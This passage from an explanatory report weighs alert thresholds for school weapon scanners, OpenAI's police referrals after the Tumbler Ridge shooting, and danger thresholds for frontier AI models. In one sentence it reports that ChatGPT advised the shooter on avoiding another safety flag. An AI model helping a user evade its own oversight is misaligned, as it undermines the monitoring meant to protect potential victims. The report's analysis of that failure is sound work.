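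The FTC's main example is a student who carried a seven-inch knife into a school in October 2022 and stabbed another student with it. The BBC's *AI scanner used in hundreds of US schools misses knives* identifies the school as Proctor High School in Utica, New York, whose scanners were part of a $3.7 million system. KSL's *FTC settles with weapons detector company used in Utah schools* cites the complaint as saying that school officials raised the scanners' sensitivity after the stabbing, and the false-alarm rate doubled to 50%.

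The FTC doesn't define that rate in its announcement. If it means that half of the unarmed students set off the scanner, a school with 1,000 students would have to search about 500 of them every morning instead of 250. At 30 seconds a search, four staff members would need just over an hour. They would mostly find laptops, binders and water bottles. Unless such a scanner catches well over half of the weapons, the school could do as well by searching every second student.

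The Intercept (2023) gives a different order of events, in which, before the stabbing, Evolv told the district to use the highest setting and a scanner then flagged a seven-year-old's lunch box as a bomb. If the high school's scanner was also on that setting, no adjustment would have caught the knife. A scanner also twice missed the gun on a state trooper's hip, Utica's acting superintendent told Louisville Public Media (2023).

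In 2023, Evolv introduced a more sensitive setting to detect more knives. It warned schools that the scanners would still miss some knives and raise more false alarms, and that schools might need more staff. It also advised them to add conveyor belts so that staff could divert harmless items. The FTC pointed out that this made the scanners more like traditional metal detectors, which EFF, a digital-rights group, says cost a fifth as much. Even at ordinary settings, staff can be the larger expense. KSL reports that one Utah district pays $280,000 for a four-year lease and $250,000 a year for people to run the scanners.

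Evolv says the FTC "did not challenge the core efficacy" of its products, only how it had described them in past marketing. The settlement carried no financial penalty and let some customers cancel contracts covering about 4% of the company's scanners, according to SecurityInfoWatch's *Evolv announces resolution of FTC inquiry*. Evolv says only five of the 65 eligible customers asked to cancel. The Utah district calls its scanners an effective deterrent and says students have brought fewer weapons to school since it installed them.

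Evolv is right that the case was about advertising, and no court tested the allegations because the company settled. But FTC commissioner Ferguson summarises the complaint as alleging that the scanners didn't reliably detect guns and knives at average sensitivity, which is a claim about how well they work. The low number of cancellations isn't strong evidence either way, because a school rarely learns about the weapons its scanners miss, and replacing the scanners is expensive. Utica spent another $250,000 on new ones for its high schools.

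### Few independent tests

Evolv advertised a test by the National Center for Spectator Sports Safety and Security as the work of a "fully independent third party". According to Ferguson, the FTC alleges that Evolv helped design the test and worked with the centre to remove negative information from the report.

According to a BBC article republished by MyJoyOnline, the scanner missed large knives in 42% of 24 walk-throughs in one set of tests. That is 10 misses, and with so few trials the true miss rate could plausibly be between about 25% and 60%.

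EFF cites a New York subway trial in which 2,749 scans produced 118 false alarms, and police recovered 12 knives and no guns. The false-alarm rate was about 4%, and if all the knives came from alerts, about 9% of alerts were true. The trial can't show how many weapons the scanners missed, because officers would have had to search people who set off no alarm to find them.

IPVM, which researches security equipment, puts Evolv's false-alarm rate at between 5% and 60%. A single figure is therefore of little use to a school without the sensitivity setting and a description of what people were carrying. A student with a laptop and a metal water bottle is more likely to set off a false alarm than a subway passenger with a phone and keys.

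Independent tests of gun-detecting cameras are harder still to find, so most of the public evidence comes from incidents.

### The gun that the cameras missed in Nashville

On 22 January 2025, a 17-year-old shot and killed a classmate at Antioch High School in Nashville, wounded another, and then killed himself. The district had been using Omnilert in all its schools since February 2024. The software didn't detect his gun, so there was no alert for anyone to review.

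According to ABC 17 News, district officials said the shooter was too far from the cameras, while Omnilert's chief executive said the gun wasn't visible. A distant gun takes up only a few pixels, so the software may have given it a low score. A lower threshold might have caught it, but might also have flagged many more phones and umbrellas. If the gun was out of sight, no threshold would have helped, and the district needed cameras in other places.

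Omnilert blames the district's choice of which cameras to connect. It also points out that the same camera raised an alert when police officers drew their guns after the shooting, according to WPLN. The alert is good evidence that the system was on and could recognise a gun, but a weapon held in plain view by an officer is easy to detect. The district has since connected more cameras and added a second detection system in its middle and high schools.

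### The false alarm in Baltimore County

On the evening of 20 October 2025, 16-year-old Taki Allen was eating crisps with friends outside Kenwood High School in Maryland after football practice. Omnilert's software flagged him as possibly holding a gun. A company spokesperson told CBS News (*Baltimore County students sue over AI system*) that the image closely resembled a gun and that Omnilert's staff verified and forwarded it within seconds.

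The district's own account of what followed is in Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025).

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 7:04 pm | Omnilert sends the alert to the district |
| 7:05–7:06 pm | Two school safety managers and a police department liaison review the alert and cancel it |
| 7:17 pm | The principal reports the alert to the school's police officer, who calls the local precinct |
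| 7:23 pm | The first officer arrives |

Officers drew their guns, ordered Allen to the ground and handcuffed him. In a lawsuit, he and three friends say that police handcuffed and searched all four of them.

Maryland's inspector general for education investigated why police came after the district had cancelled the alert. The Baltimore Banner reports that 15 people received the alert, five from the school system and ten from the police. Only the safety department was supposed to act on it, and the others received it for information. The principal opened the link in her text message, watched the video and enlarged the image. She didn't notice the cancellation until after police had cleared the grounds.

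According to UA.News' *US students sue over AI weapon alert triggered by chips*, the principal had received no training on Omnilert and wrote to the school's officer that the object "might not" be a weapon. The officers who arrived were responding to a report of "a suspicious person with a weapon", which left out her doubt.

School officials said the system had worked as intended. The review did work, since staff cancelled the alert 17 minutes before the first officer arrived. But the district sent the unreviewed alert to everyone at once and relied on a second message to cancel it. If the first message had gone only to the reviewers, the principal would have had nothing to report. However, staff in the building would then hear about a real gun a minute or two later and have less time to lock doors.

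The inspector general recommended reconsidering how many people receive alerts, having everyone use the same app instead of text messages, and training staff and police twice a year. WMAR's *State officials say AI system didn't discriminate based on color* also reports the finding that the school system loses control of an alert once the police are involved.

The inspector general also found no racial bias, reasoning that the software detects objects and doesn't use information about race. Allen is Black, and his grandfather disputes the finding. The reasoning is weak, because such software can still make more mistakes with some groups than others, for example if it has trouble distinguishing a dark object from a dark hand in poor light. To settle the question, somebody would have to compare false-alarm rates between groups.

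According to Bot Mutiny's *Omnilert Sued Over AI Gun Alert on Doritos Bag* (2026), the students allege in their lawsuit that the software flagged the bag with 90% confidence. If that were a calibrated probability, about nine in ten such alerts would be for real guns. The inspector general found that fewer than 1% of the district's thousands of alerts since 2023 required calling the police. Some of the rest may have been correct detections of officers' own guns. Even so, unless alerts with 90% confidence are very rare, the figure can't be a calibrated probability.

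### How the response changes the threshold

A district worried about a repeat of Nashville will want a lower threshold than one worried about a repeat of Kenwood. Under the expected-cost rule, both need to know what happens after an alert before they can choose. When the alert is false, a reviewer loses a few seconds looking at a harmless image. A lockdown frightens a whole school, as happened when another company's software mistook a clarinet for a gun, according to Futurism's *Company Behind AI School Surveillance System in Major Trouble*. An armed response can injure or kill the student.

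Suppose that sending armed police to a harmless student does 500 units of harm, and sending them to a student with a gun prevents 5,000. Police should then go when the chance of a gun is at least 500/5,500, or about 9%. Suppose that sending an unarmed staff member instead does 5 units of harm if the student is harmless, and prevents 2,500 if the student has a gun, after subtracting the danger to the staff member. The threshold for that response is 5/2,505, or about 0.2%.

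Guns are so rare that, without human review, few alerts have at least a 9% chance of being a real gun. Suppose a large district's cameras film students holding ten million objects a year, and ten of these are guns. If the software detects eight of the guns and flags 0.02% of the harmless objects, it produces about 2,000 false alarms, and only 0.4% of its alerts are for guns.

Now suppose reviewers look at every alert. They recognise seven of the eight guns and wrongly confirm 1% of the harmless objects, or 20. Of the 27 confirmed alerts, about 26% are true. If the reviewers instead confirm 20% of the harmless objects out of caution, that share drops to 1.7%.

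| Response | Guns reached | Harmless students confronted | Harm prevented | Harm caused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Police go to every alert | 8 | 2,000 | 40,000 | 1,000,000 |
| A member of staff goes to every alert | 8 | 2,000 | 20,000 | 10,000 |
| Police go after a strict review | 7 | 20 | 35,000 | 10,000 |
| Police go after a lenient review | 7 | 400 | 35,000 | 200,000 |

If police go to every alert, the system does 25 times as much harm as it prevents. With a strict review, it prevents 3.5 times as much harm as it causes, even though the reviewers dismiss one real gun and about three quarters of the armed responses still go to harmless students. Officers who know that most responses are to false alarms might approach more carefully than officers who expect an armed person, which would reduce the harm from each false alarm.

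With reviewers in place, the district has two thresholds to set. The software's threshold can be low, because its false alarms only take up reviewers' time. At a minute each, 2,000 alerts a year take about 33 hours to review. The reviewers' threshold has to be much higher, because police act on the alerts that reviewers confirm. Raising the software's threshold after an incident like Kenwood would save a few hours of reviewing but risk missing more guns.

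Human review helps only if reviewers catch the software's mistakes. Omnilert's staff saw the image of Allen and passed it on, and reviewers who see the same unclear image as the software may often do the same. Video from before and after the alert, or from another camera, would give them better evidence. Reviewers also know that dismissing a real gun could get people killed, so they have a strong reason to pass on doubtful alerts unless the district tells them what a false alarm can lead to.

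The benefit of an early alert is also uncertain. According to Futurism, David Riedman, who maintains a database of American school shootings, says he has never seen one that lacked notification. He thinks the money could have gone to a counsellor or other help for a student in crisis. If he is right that faster notification adds little, a response to a real gun might prevent only 1,000 units of harm instead of 5,000. The threshold for sending armed police would then rise to 33%, which even the strict review, at 26%, wouldn't meet.

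### What schools and parents can find out

Doing this calculation for a real school requires knowing how often the system misses weapons and raises false alarms at the setting in use. Companies have been slow to provide such figures. Evolv told Business Insider that some items may get through depending on the sensitivity "on a particular day". Truth in Advertising documents that Evolv went from promising "weapons-free zones" to promising "safer zones" over about a year. NDTV's *US School Shooting Survivor Sues AI Gun Detection Company* reports that a survivor of the Nashville shooting is suing Omnilert and alleges that the company's website did not mention false alerts until after the attack.

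The FTC's settlement bans Evolv from misrepresenting its detection and false-alarm rates, but the requirements the FTC lists don't include publishing those rates for each setting. A school can ask for these rates in its contract. It can also test the system by having staff carry dummy weapons past the scanners or cameras, and it can count the alerts that reach the police.

Some local officials have started to look at these contracts. Parker and Pryce report that after the Kenwood incident, a Baltimore city councilman said he would propose an oversight resolution. The city's schools have a $5.5 million contract with Evolv, and the county's schools have a $2.6 million contract with Omnilert.

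Allen and his friends sued Omnilert, the county, its school board and individual officials on 17 November 2026. Griffith (2026) reports in *Students sue Baltimore County schools* that they accuse school officials of using the technology with no protocols against false alerts. The Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law, which represents them, says on its web page *Omnilert* that they want damages and a court order. The order would bar the county from using Omnilert or similar systems until it has adequate procedures for verifying alerts, communicating cancellations and training staff. They could win all of this without any change to the software's threshold. Omnilert says it is reviewing the complaint and that an alert cancelled after human review shouldn't lead to any further action.

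## When a chatbot company reports a user to the police

A company that runs a chatbot usually has only a user's words to go on, whereas a school's weapon detector looks for an object. A few of the users who write about killing people intend to do it, but many others are writing a thriller, asking about the news, or venting anger they will never act on. When the company finds such a conversation, it has to decide whether to tell the police. People may die if it fails to report a real threat, but a mistaken report may send officers to a harmless person's door.

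### From an automated flag to the police

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes how the company decides whether to report a ChatGPT user to the police. Software scans conversations and flags some of them. Trained staff then read each flagged conversation in context, including the user's behaviour over time, and can dismiss it, ban the user or escalate the case. Investigators assess the escalated cases against structured criteria, and OpenAI notifies the police about the most serious ones. The thresholds it has published are all qualitative.

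| Step | Threshold in OpenAI's words | What a mistake does to a harmless user |
|---|---|---|
| Automated flag | "signals that may indicate policy violations or harmful activity" | A stranger reads the conversation |
| Account ban | "a bannable offense" | The user loses the account and can appeal |
| In-depth investigation | "indicators of potentially serious, real-world harm" | Staff examine the case more closely |
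| Police referral | "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others" | Police may visit, search or arrest the user |

Consistent with the expected-cost rule, the police referral needs the strongest evidence because a mistaken referral does the most harm. The steps also protect different things. A ban stops ChatGPT from helping someone plan an attack, but it does little to protect the people that person might attack without ChatGPT's help. After a ban, OpenAI can also no longer monitor the user unless they open another account.

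OpenAI treats suicidal users differently. CADE Project's *ChatGPT safety checks may trigger police action* reports that the company doesn't automatically refer them to the police, out of respect for their privacy. In these cases the user is the person at risk, and a crisis line or a relative might help them more than the police would. If a teenager in acute distress has an account linked to their parents' accounts, OpenAI may notify the parents.

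### Tumbler Ridge

In June 2025, OpenAI's software flagged the account of Jesse Van Rootselaar, a teenager from Tumbler Ridge in British Columbia. Staff reviewed the account and banned it, but the company didn't tell the police. O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice-president of global policy, explained the decision in a letter to Evan Solomon, Canada's AI minister. She wrote that staff, based on what they could see at the time, "did not identify credible and imminent planning" that met the threshold for a referral.

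On 10 February 2026, Van Rootselaar, 18, killed her mother and half-brother at home, five students and an educational assistant at Tumbler Ridge Secondary School, and then herself. Global News' *OpenAI loses bid to keep Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT logs secret* reports 27 people injured.

OpenAI has confirmed that her account was flagged, that human reviewers examined it, and that the company banned it and decided not to refer the case to the police. It has also confirmed that she used a second account, which it discovered only after her name became public.

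It is less certain what its staff thought. *Ottawa says Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT report raises 'serious questions' about OpenAI* (Vennavally-Rao, 2026) cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that some safety staff wanted to alert the police and that the company decided against it. Plaintiffs in the lawsuits that followed allege that two employees who reviewed the account saw a credible threat and recommended contacting the Canadian authorities. British Columbia alleges that the company's leaders rejected this recommendation, according to Law360's *British Columbia Joins In Blaming OpenAI In School Shooting*. The province's complaint relies partly on the *Journal*'s reporting, so it isn't fully independent confirmation. The complaint also cites whistleblowers, according to Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Knew of Alarming Chats Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting* (2026).

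The American magazine *Mother Jones* first made the contents of the accounts public, after its reporter read large parts of them. According to his report, OpenAI banned the first account over talk of attacking a famous shopping mall. In the second account, ChatGPT gave advice on how to avoid another flag. On the day of the attack, Van Rootselaar asked what times of day school shootings happen. OpenAI hasn't answered the reporter's question about whether its systems ever flagged the second account.

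OpenAI's lawyers say that none of the user's more than 10,000 messages mentioned the school, and that the user went from sending about 30 messages a day to about three from November 2025, according to Infobae's *OpenAI pidió a un juez que desestime 41 demandas por el tiroteo* (2026). OpenAI can reasonably argue that it couldn't have warned the school, because the messages never mentioned it. That is a weaker reason for not telling the police about the user, whose account OpenAI had closed for violent content.

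### The trouble with "imminent"

The attack came almost eight months after the flag, so in June 2025 it wasn't imminent in the ordinary sense of the word. OpenAI's staff could therefore have applied the criterion correctly and still missed the case.

Under the expected-cost rule, the timing of the harm matters mainly because waiting may bring better evidence. A doctor who is unsure about sepsis, for example, can examine the patient again in an hour. OpenAI lost much of its chance to gather more evidence when it closed the account. Once staff have decided on a ban, they should ask how likely the user is ever to attack someone, because they may not get another chance to assess the user.

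Warning signs are easy to see after a shooting. OpenAI hasn't said how many accounts it banned in 2025 over similar conversations. If there were 20, referring them all to the police would have been a small burden for a chance to prevent this attack. But if there were 20,000, the police would have had little to distinguish the report about her from the rest.

People can also disagree about whether a case meets a threshold defined in words. If the allegations are right, OpenAI's employees and its leaders considered the same conversations and disagreed about whether the threat was credible. A company can measure such disagreement by giving several reviewers the same anonymised cases and counting how often they agree.

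### The revised criteria

TechNadu's *ChatGPT Conversations May Be Reviewed and Sent to Police If Deemed ‘Dangerous’* reports that OpenAI had earlier described its threshold as "an imminent threat of serious physical harm to others". In her letter of 26 February 2026, O'Leary wrote that the company had made its criteria more flexible. Staff now recognise that a user may be about to commit an attack without ever mentioning its target, means and timing. Mental health and behavioural experts help with difficult cases.

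Suppose a user writes for weeks about wanting to kill his classmates and asks about guns, but never names a day. Staff who require a target, a means and a time might close the case because the time is missing. Under the revised criteria, they can weigh the whole pattern. This should catch more attackers, who have no reason to type out a complete plan, but it will also catch more people who only fantasize about violence. OpenAI hasn't published how much other evidence it takes to make up for a missing detail, so outsiders can't tell how far the threshold has moved.

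O'Leary also wrote that OpenAI would refer Van Rootselaar's first account if it discovered the account today. That is a significant admission, but it is easy to make about one case whose outcome the company knows. A better test would be to have reviewers who don't know the outcomes apply the new criteria to a year of old cases, then count the extra referrals. *Ottawa demands OpenAI revisit ChatGPT messages flagged for safety reasons* (Osman, 2026) reports that Solomon asked for something close to this in March. He wanted OpenAI to reassess every message it had flagged in the past year and consider referring it to the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP).

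The order of events gives that request more force. O'Leary wrote that OpenAI's work with outside experts began "several months" before her letter, and therefore before the shooting. When a company lowers its threshold, some cases it has already closed will meet the new one, as Van Rootselaar's did. The letter doesn't give the date of the threshold change or mention any review of old bans.

OpenAI promised a direct contact for Canadian police, better detection of banned users who return, and periodic reviews of the thresholds in its automated systems. BetaKit's *Evan Solomon will meet Sam Altman as OpenAI faces pressure* reports that Solomon replied that he had not yet seen a detailed plan. By April, Canada's AI safety institute had access to OpenAI's protocols and was working on a report, according to meadowlakeNOW's *Minister says AI safety institute now looking at OpenAI protocols* (2026).

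### More than 200 referrals

OpenAI announced on 30 October 2026 that it had made over 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter, and that these were helping to disrupt violent plots. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, points out that the company didn't say which countries the referrals went to, how many led to arrests, how many users it had drawn them from, or how the total compared with earlier quarters.

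Without data on outcomes, the number of referrals doesn't show how accurate they were. If 150 of the 200 users were planning violence, OpenAI's reviewers are very accurate, but if only five were, OpenAI referred 195 people to the police who were not. Nor can anyone calculate the sensitivity, which is the share of dangerous users who were referred, because that requires knowing how many OpenAI missed. A rise in referrals next quarter could mean more violence, a lower threshold, or more users.

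An arrest doesn't settle the matter either. OpenAI supported its claim with news reports of two cases. In one, a Brazilian farmer was accused of discussing plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. According to Rijo, OpenAI told the FBI, which told the Brazilian government. Police held the farmer for 54 days and released him on 13 August with an electronic tag. He must therefore have been arrested in June, so the referral can't have been one of the 200. He denies guilt. His lawyer says OpenAI sent only the farmer's side of the conversation, which would make it harder for investigators to tell a plan from a story he was writing with the chatbot.

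OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page lists 126,597 child-safety reports to a US clearing house between January and June 2026, or about 63,000 a quarter, which is more than 300 times the number of police referrals for violence. Software can recognise known abuse images by matching them against a database, but there is no such database of sincere threats. US law also requires companies to report the abuse material they find.

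OpenAI has promised a Community Safety Report in early 2027, covering July to December 2026, and another every six months after that. It will include anonymised examples and "relevant data", but the company hasn't committed to publishing specific figures. To be useful for judging the threshold, the report would need to include the number of conversations flagged, reviewed and referred, what police found in each country, and any attacks by users whom staff had reviewed but not referred.

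### One mistake per million users

Among 1.2 billion weekly users, one wrong flag per million comes to 1,200 a week. If OpenAI passed them all to the police, it would report more than 62,000 harmless people a year.

Its actual total is far lower, at 200 referrals a quarter. That is about 15 a week, or one a week for every 80 million users. Even if every referral were a mistake, the false-alarm rate would still look excellent.

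An invented example shows how the chain could lead to about 15 referrals a week. Ten users a week reveal a real plan for violence. The software flags nine of them, along with one in 20,000 of all other users.

| Stage | Users with a real plan | Other users | Share with a real plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| All users | 10 | 1.2 billion | 1 in 120 million |
| Flagged by software | 9 | 60,000 | 0.015% |
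| Escalated by reviewers | 8 | 600 | 1.3% |
| Referred under strict criteria | 5 | 10 | 33% |
| Referred under looser criteria | 7 | 110 | 6% |

Reviewing the flags at five minutes per conversation would take 5,000 hours a week, which is full-time work for 125 people. These reviewers would read the private conversations of 60,000 harmless users to pass on 600. Most of the loss of privacy therefore happens before anyone considers calling the police, and raising the referral threshold would not reduce that loss.

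With looser criteria, the company would refer two more users with real plans to the police, along with 100 more harmless ones. Only about 2% of the additional referrals would be correct.

### Lives, privacy and trust

Whether those additional referrals are worth making depends on what the police do with them. If they send armed officers, and the harms are the same as in the school example, the threshold is again about 9% and the looser criteria aren't worth using. If they instead send two officers to talk to the user, and a needless visit does 20 units of harm rather than 500, the threshold falls to 20/5,020, or 0.4%, and the looser criteria would be well worth using.

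The case for a lower threshold is strong where police respond calmly, because frightening someone for half an hour is a much smaller harm than eight deaths. But OpenAI doesn't control how police respond. It can't expect a small-town force in Canada, a sheriff in Florida and the police in Brazil to treat the same message alike, and in some countries a police visit could lead to abuse. A company with users everywhere might need different thresholds for different places, or at least a contact who can tell it what officers found. Schools can have a person review the evidence before an armed response, but a chatbot company's reviewers have no camera footage to check.

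Kevin Leyton-Brown, a computer scientist at the University of British Columbia, expects the tighter rules to lead to more wrong flags. In CityNews' *Expert warns of incorrect flagging amid OpenAI standard review* (2026), he recalls parents who got into trouble with automated reporting systems for photographing their child in the bath, and innocent travellers who struggled to get off no-fly lists. In both cases, the harm lasted long after the mistake. A police file on a harmless ChatGPT user might also outlast the visit, in which case the 20 units in the calculation above would be too low.

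Another risk is that people will stop confiding in the chatbot. Many users were angry when OpenAI disclosed that it might pass conversations to the police. Futurism quotes a public defender worried about the loss of confidentiality, and notes that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had recently called for the kind of privacy patients have with a doctor or therapist.

People who stop confiding also become harder to detect. In the example, the looser criteria identify seven users with real plans instead of five. If three in ten of those seven kept quiet because they had heard about the new rules, the looser criteria would identify only 4.9 on average, slightly fewer than the strict ones. Users who would never hurt anyone might also stop confiding, and miss a reply that could have directed them to a crisis line. There are no figures on the size of this effect, and people who confide in ChatGPT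 may rarely read about its referral policy. Still, OpenAI can't assume that a lower threshold always catches more attackers.

Some responses don't involve the police. *ChatGPT teen safety* (Constantin, 2026) reports that since July, OpenAI has alerted parents with linked accounts when it deactivates a teenager's account over violence. The company also plans to let ChatGPT end a conversation when a user seems fixated on violence, and to pause the account if this continues. A needless alert to a parent usually does less harm than a needless report to the police, so the threshold for alerting parents can be lower. But alerting a parent would be of little use when the user is an adult or when the parent is the one in danger.

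### The therapist's duty

Therapists have faced the same conflict for decades. In 1969, a patient told a psychologist at the University of California that he meant to kill a young woman. The psychologist informed the campus police, who detained the man briefly and let him go. Nobody warned the woman, and he killed her about two months later. In *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), the California Supreme Court held that therapists must take reasonable care to protect the intended victim when they find, or should have found, that a patient poses a serious danger of violence.

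California has since narrowed the duty by statute. A therapist is liable only if the patient has communicated a serious threat of physical violence against a "reasonably identifiable" victim. OpenAI's revised criteria are broader than the therapist's duty in that they allow a referral when the user names no target.

A therapist also has better evidence. Leyton-Brown observes that a psychiatrist forms an opinion of the patient while they talk, whereas the chatbot just carries on the conversation. The therapist can ask whether the patient owns a gun, arrange to see them again the next day, or suggest a hospital stay. OpenAI's reviewers usually see the conversation after it has ended.

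Scale also makes it harder to compare chatbot companies with therapists. A therapist with 50 patients who wrongly reports one patient in 1,000 each year will make one mistaken report every 20 years on average. The same error rate among 1.2 billion users would produce 1.2 million mistaken reports a year. A reporting rule that works for therapists could overwhelm the police if a chatbot company adopted it without much stricter screening.

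Mark Stacey, whose wife was killed in the attack, argues that OpenAI owed a duty to protect others. The company replied in November that neither it nor ChatGPT is a licensed psychotherapist under California law. That is a good point about the law's wording, but *Tarasoff* was based on the reasoning that someone who learns of a serious danger may be the only person able to prevent it, and OpenAI's staff had read at least some of the conversations. Altman's wish for doctor-like privacy doesn't answer this argument, since a therapist's promise of confidentiality has an exception for such dangers.

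### Users who ask about biological weapons

OpenAI has also banned users without reporting them in cases where the potential harm is far greater than that of a shooting. The Decoder's *Hundreds asked ChatGPT for poison and bioweapon recipes* relays a *Wall Street Journal* report that, since the summer of 2025, hundreds of users had asked how to build biological weapons or make poisons. OpenAI suspended their accounts but reported none of them to the authorities, and the law didn't require it to.

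The word "imminent" may again be part of the reason. Someone who asks how to make a biological weapon may never name a victim and could be years away from having the weapon, so a threshold that requires imminence excludes such cases. But if the attack would do 1,000 times as much harm as a shooting, and a referral were as likely to stop it, the expected-cost rule would call for a referral at roughly a thousandth of the probability required for a shooting.

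Most of those who ask are probably curious, and some may be students or novelists. Executives reportedly worried that too many refusals would block health researchers. But a few hundred reports a year wouldn't be too many, because OpenAI already sends the police more than that over violence. Staff could refer only users who persist after a refusal or ask about obtaining materials, and send those cases to specialists instead of a local police station. Safeguards that withhold the instructions don't alert anyone to a user who is looking for them elsewhere.

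### Courts and Parliament

Victims' families filed seven lawsuits over Tumbler Ridge in April 2026. Teachers, students and a principal filed more in September, accusing OpenAI of a "conscious decision" not to warn the authorities, according to Claims Journal (2026). British Columbia sued on 21 September, seeking damages and a court order to change how the company handles conversations that could lead to violence. Altman had said in an April letter that he regretted the failure to alert the police.

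By November, a federal court in California had 41 of these lawsuits before it. OpenAI has asked the judge to dismiss them, arguing that it had no duty to notify the police and that the US Constitution protects chatbot conversations as free speech. It also wants the cases heard in British Columbia, and the judge set a hearing on that request for 17 December.

On 3 December, a California judge rejected most of OpenAI's request to keep the conversations secret. Infobae's *Una jueza de California rechazó ocultar las conversaciones de ChatGPT* (2026) reports that she ordered the plaintiffs' complaints made public on 8 December with only a few redactions, such as instructions for making weapons. The two sides must still agree on redactions to the full chat records. The records could show what OpenAI's reviewers saw in June 2025, but not how many similar conversations they saw that week.

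OpenAI uses a similar defence in Florida, where victims' families and survivors are suing over a 2025 shooting at Florida State University. The company says it could not have known the gunman's plans and had no duty to warn, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. It is harder for OpenAI to argue that it could not have known about the plans in the Tumbler Ridge case, because staff had reviewed the account. If courts impose a duty to warn only on companies that have read a user's messages, companies may decide to read fewer messages.

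Canada's government introduced Bill C-34 in June. The bill would require chatbot companies to act responsibly and to have crisis intervention protocols for cases involving self-harm, suicide or violence, according to paNOW's *Feds’ AI bill good ‘first step’* (2026). CityNews' *Experts cite child suicide, trafficking as they urge MPs* (2026) reports that a House of Commons committee was still studying it on 19 November. British Columbia's attorney general welcomed the bill but said it fell short of what the province wanted, and she later also asked for a change to the Criminal Code. The province's premier wants a national standard for when companies must report users.

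CIPPIC, a public-interest law clinic in Ottawa, argues that restricting young people's access to chatbots wouldn't tell companies what to do when their systems detect alarming behaviour. A reporting law could, but it would also have to address false alarms. In *The Safe Social Media Act is a threat to free speech*, Dehaas warns that companies facing large fines for leaving harmful posts online will delete any borderline post. He cites a study of German politicians' and news organisations' Facebook pages, in which 99.7% of the deleted comments were legal. Companies would have the same incentive to report too many users to the police if the law punished them for every threat they missed and ignored the harmless people they reported.

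A national standard would also cover OpenAI's competitors. In February, Solomon said the government had not yet met Google, Meta or Anthropic to discuss when they call the police, but intended to. A user OpenAI bans can open an account with any of these companies the same day. The new company's staff would not know about the ban without a referral or some way of sharing warnings.

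## Danger thresholds for frontier AI models

AI companies also set thresholds for the models themselves. A frontier model, meaning one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time, could help thousands of people do harm simultaneously, or do harm that nobody asked for. Before training, using or releasing such a model, a developer has to decide whether it is dangerous enough to need extra safeguards, or too dangerous to release.

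Danger thresholds for frontier models protect the public, including people who have never used the model. A miss means the developer releases a dangerous model with weak safeguards. A false alarm means the developer holds back a harmless model or makes it refuse legitimate work, such as helping an engineer find a security flaw before criminals do.

### Compute, capability and risk

Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, distinguish three kinds of threshold by what they measure.

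| Threshold | What it measures | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Compute | The amount of calculation used in training | The EU's AI Act imposes stricter duties above 10²⁵ operations |
| Capability | What the model can do | The model can attack well-protected software without human help |
| Risk | The probability and severity of harm | The model adds at most 1 in 10,000 to the yearly chance of a mass killing |

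Compute is the easiest to measure. Before training starts, a developer can estimate it as roughly 6 × the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in the model) × the number of tokens (fragments of text) in the training data. A model with 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens needs about 9 × 10²⁴ operations, just below the EU's threshold. But developers keep finding ways to build more capable models with the same compute. The Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), a brief from an industry body whose members include OpenAI, warns that a compute threshold can miss small dangerous models and flag large harmless ones. Koessler and colleagues recommend using compute only as a first filter.

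Risk is what the public cares about, but it is the hardest to measure. US aviation rules allow a failure that would prevent safe flight and landing to occur at most once in a billion flight hours. The Forum points out that aviation regulators could set such figures because they had accident data and understood how aircraft fail, whereas frontier AI has little history and may fail in new ways.

Most companies therefore use capability thresholds, which the Forum calls a compromise. Developers can test a model's capabilities, which are more closely related to harm than compute is. A newer approach, which the Forum credits to Meta, starts from outcomes the company wants to prevent and checks whether a model could "uniquely enable" them. The word "uniquely" could create a loophole. If two companies release equally dangerous models, neither one uniquely enables the outcome, so both could stay below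 the threshold.

### Deriving a capability threshold from a risk threshold

Koessler and colleagues recommend that companies state how much risk is tolerable, use that figure to help set capability thresholds, and then base decisions mainly on those thresholds. To link tolerable risk to capabilities, a company needs a risk model, which describes the steps by which an AI model's capabilities might lead to harm. Reactor engineers follow the same order, starting from a safety limit and ending with a trip setting.

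Suppose, using invented numbers, that 50 people a year try to carry out a mass killing by some technical means, and each has a one-in-a-million chance of succeeding without AI. The company decides that its model may add at most 1 in 10,000 to the yearly chance of an attack. If all 50 use the model, it may raise each person's chance by at most 2 in a million, to 3 in a million. The capability threshold is then a tripling of a beginner's chance of success. The company can test for this by giving volunteers harmless practice tasks with and without the model.

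The same calculation shows how good the safeguards have to be. If they turn away 19 out of 20 attackers, the model can raise the remaining attackers' chances to 41 in a million without exceeding the limit. A model that could raise their chances further needs better safeguards or must stay unreleased.

The example also shows the main objection to risk thresholds, that nobody knows the inputs. If 500 people a year would try instead of 50, the highest acceptable chance per person falls from 3 in a million to 1.2 in a million, so even a model that increases a beginner's chances by a quarter is too dangerous. A company that wants to release its model has an incentive to choose the lower estimate of how many people would try. General-purpose models have too many uses for anyone to list every path to harm. Somebody also has to decide how much risk of death is acceptable in return for the benefits.

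Koessler and colleagues argue that setting a risk threshold in advance makes it harder for a company to persuade itself later that a risk is acceptable. They say it also helps the company spend its safety budget where it reduces risk the most, and lets it replace one safeguard with a better one. They conclude that risk thresholds should inform decisions but not determine them until risk estimates improve.

 

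In the autumn of 2024, Schuett, Choi and colleagues asked 166 experts about 98 statements on thresholds, and they reported the results in *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025). The experts generally agreed that neither companies nor governments should set thresholds alone, that outsiders should be able to verify them, and that a company should disclose when a model crosses one. They also agreed that thresholds should be justified, but not on how to justify them. Schuett and colleagues did not ask whether thresholds are a good tool, and they acknowledge that this may have made thresholds seem more desirable than the experts thought.

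### An objection from safety engineering

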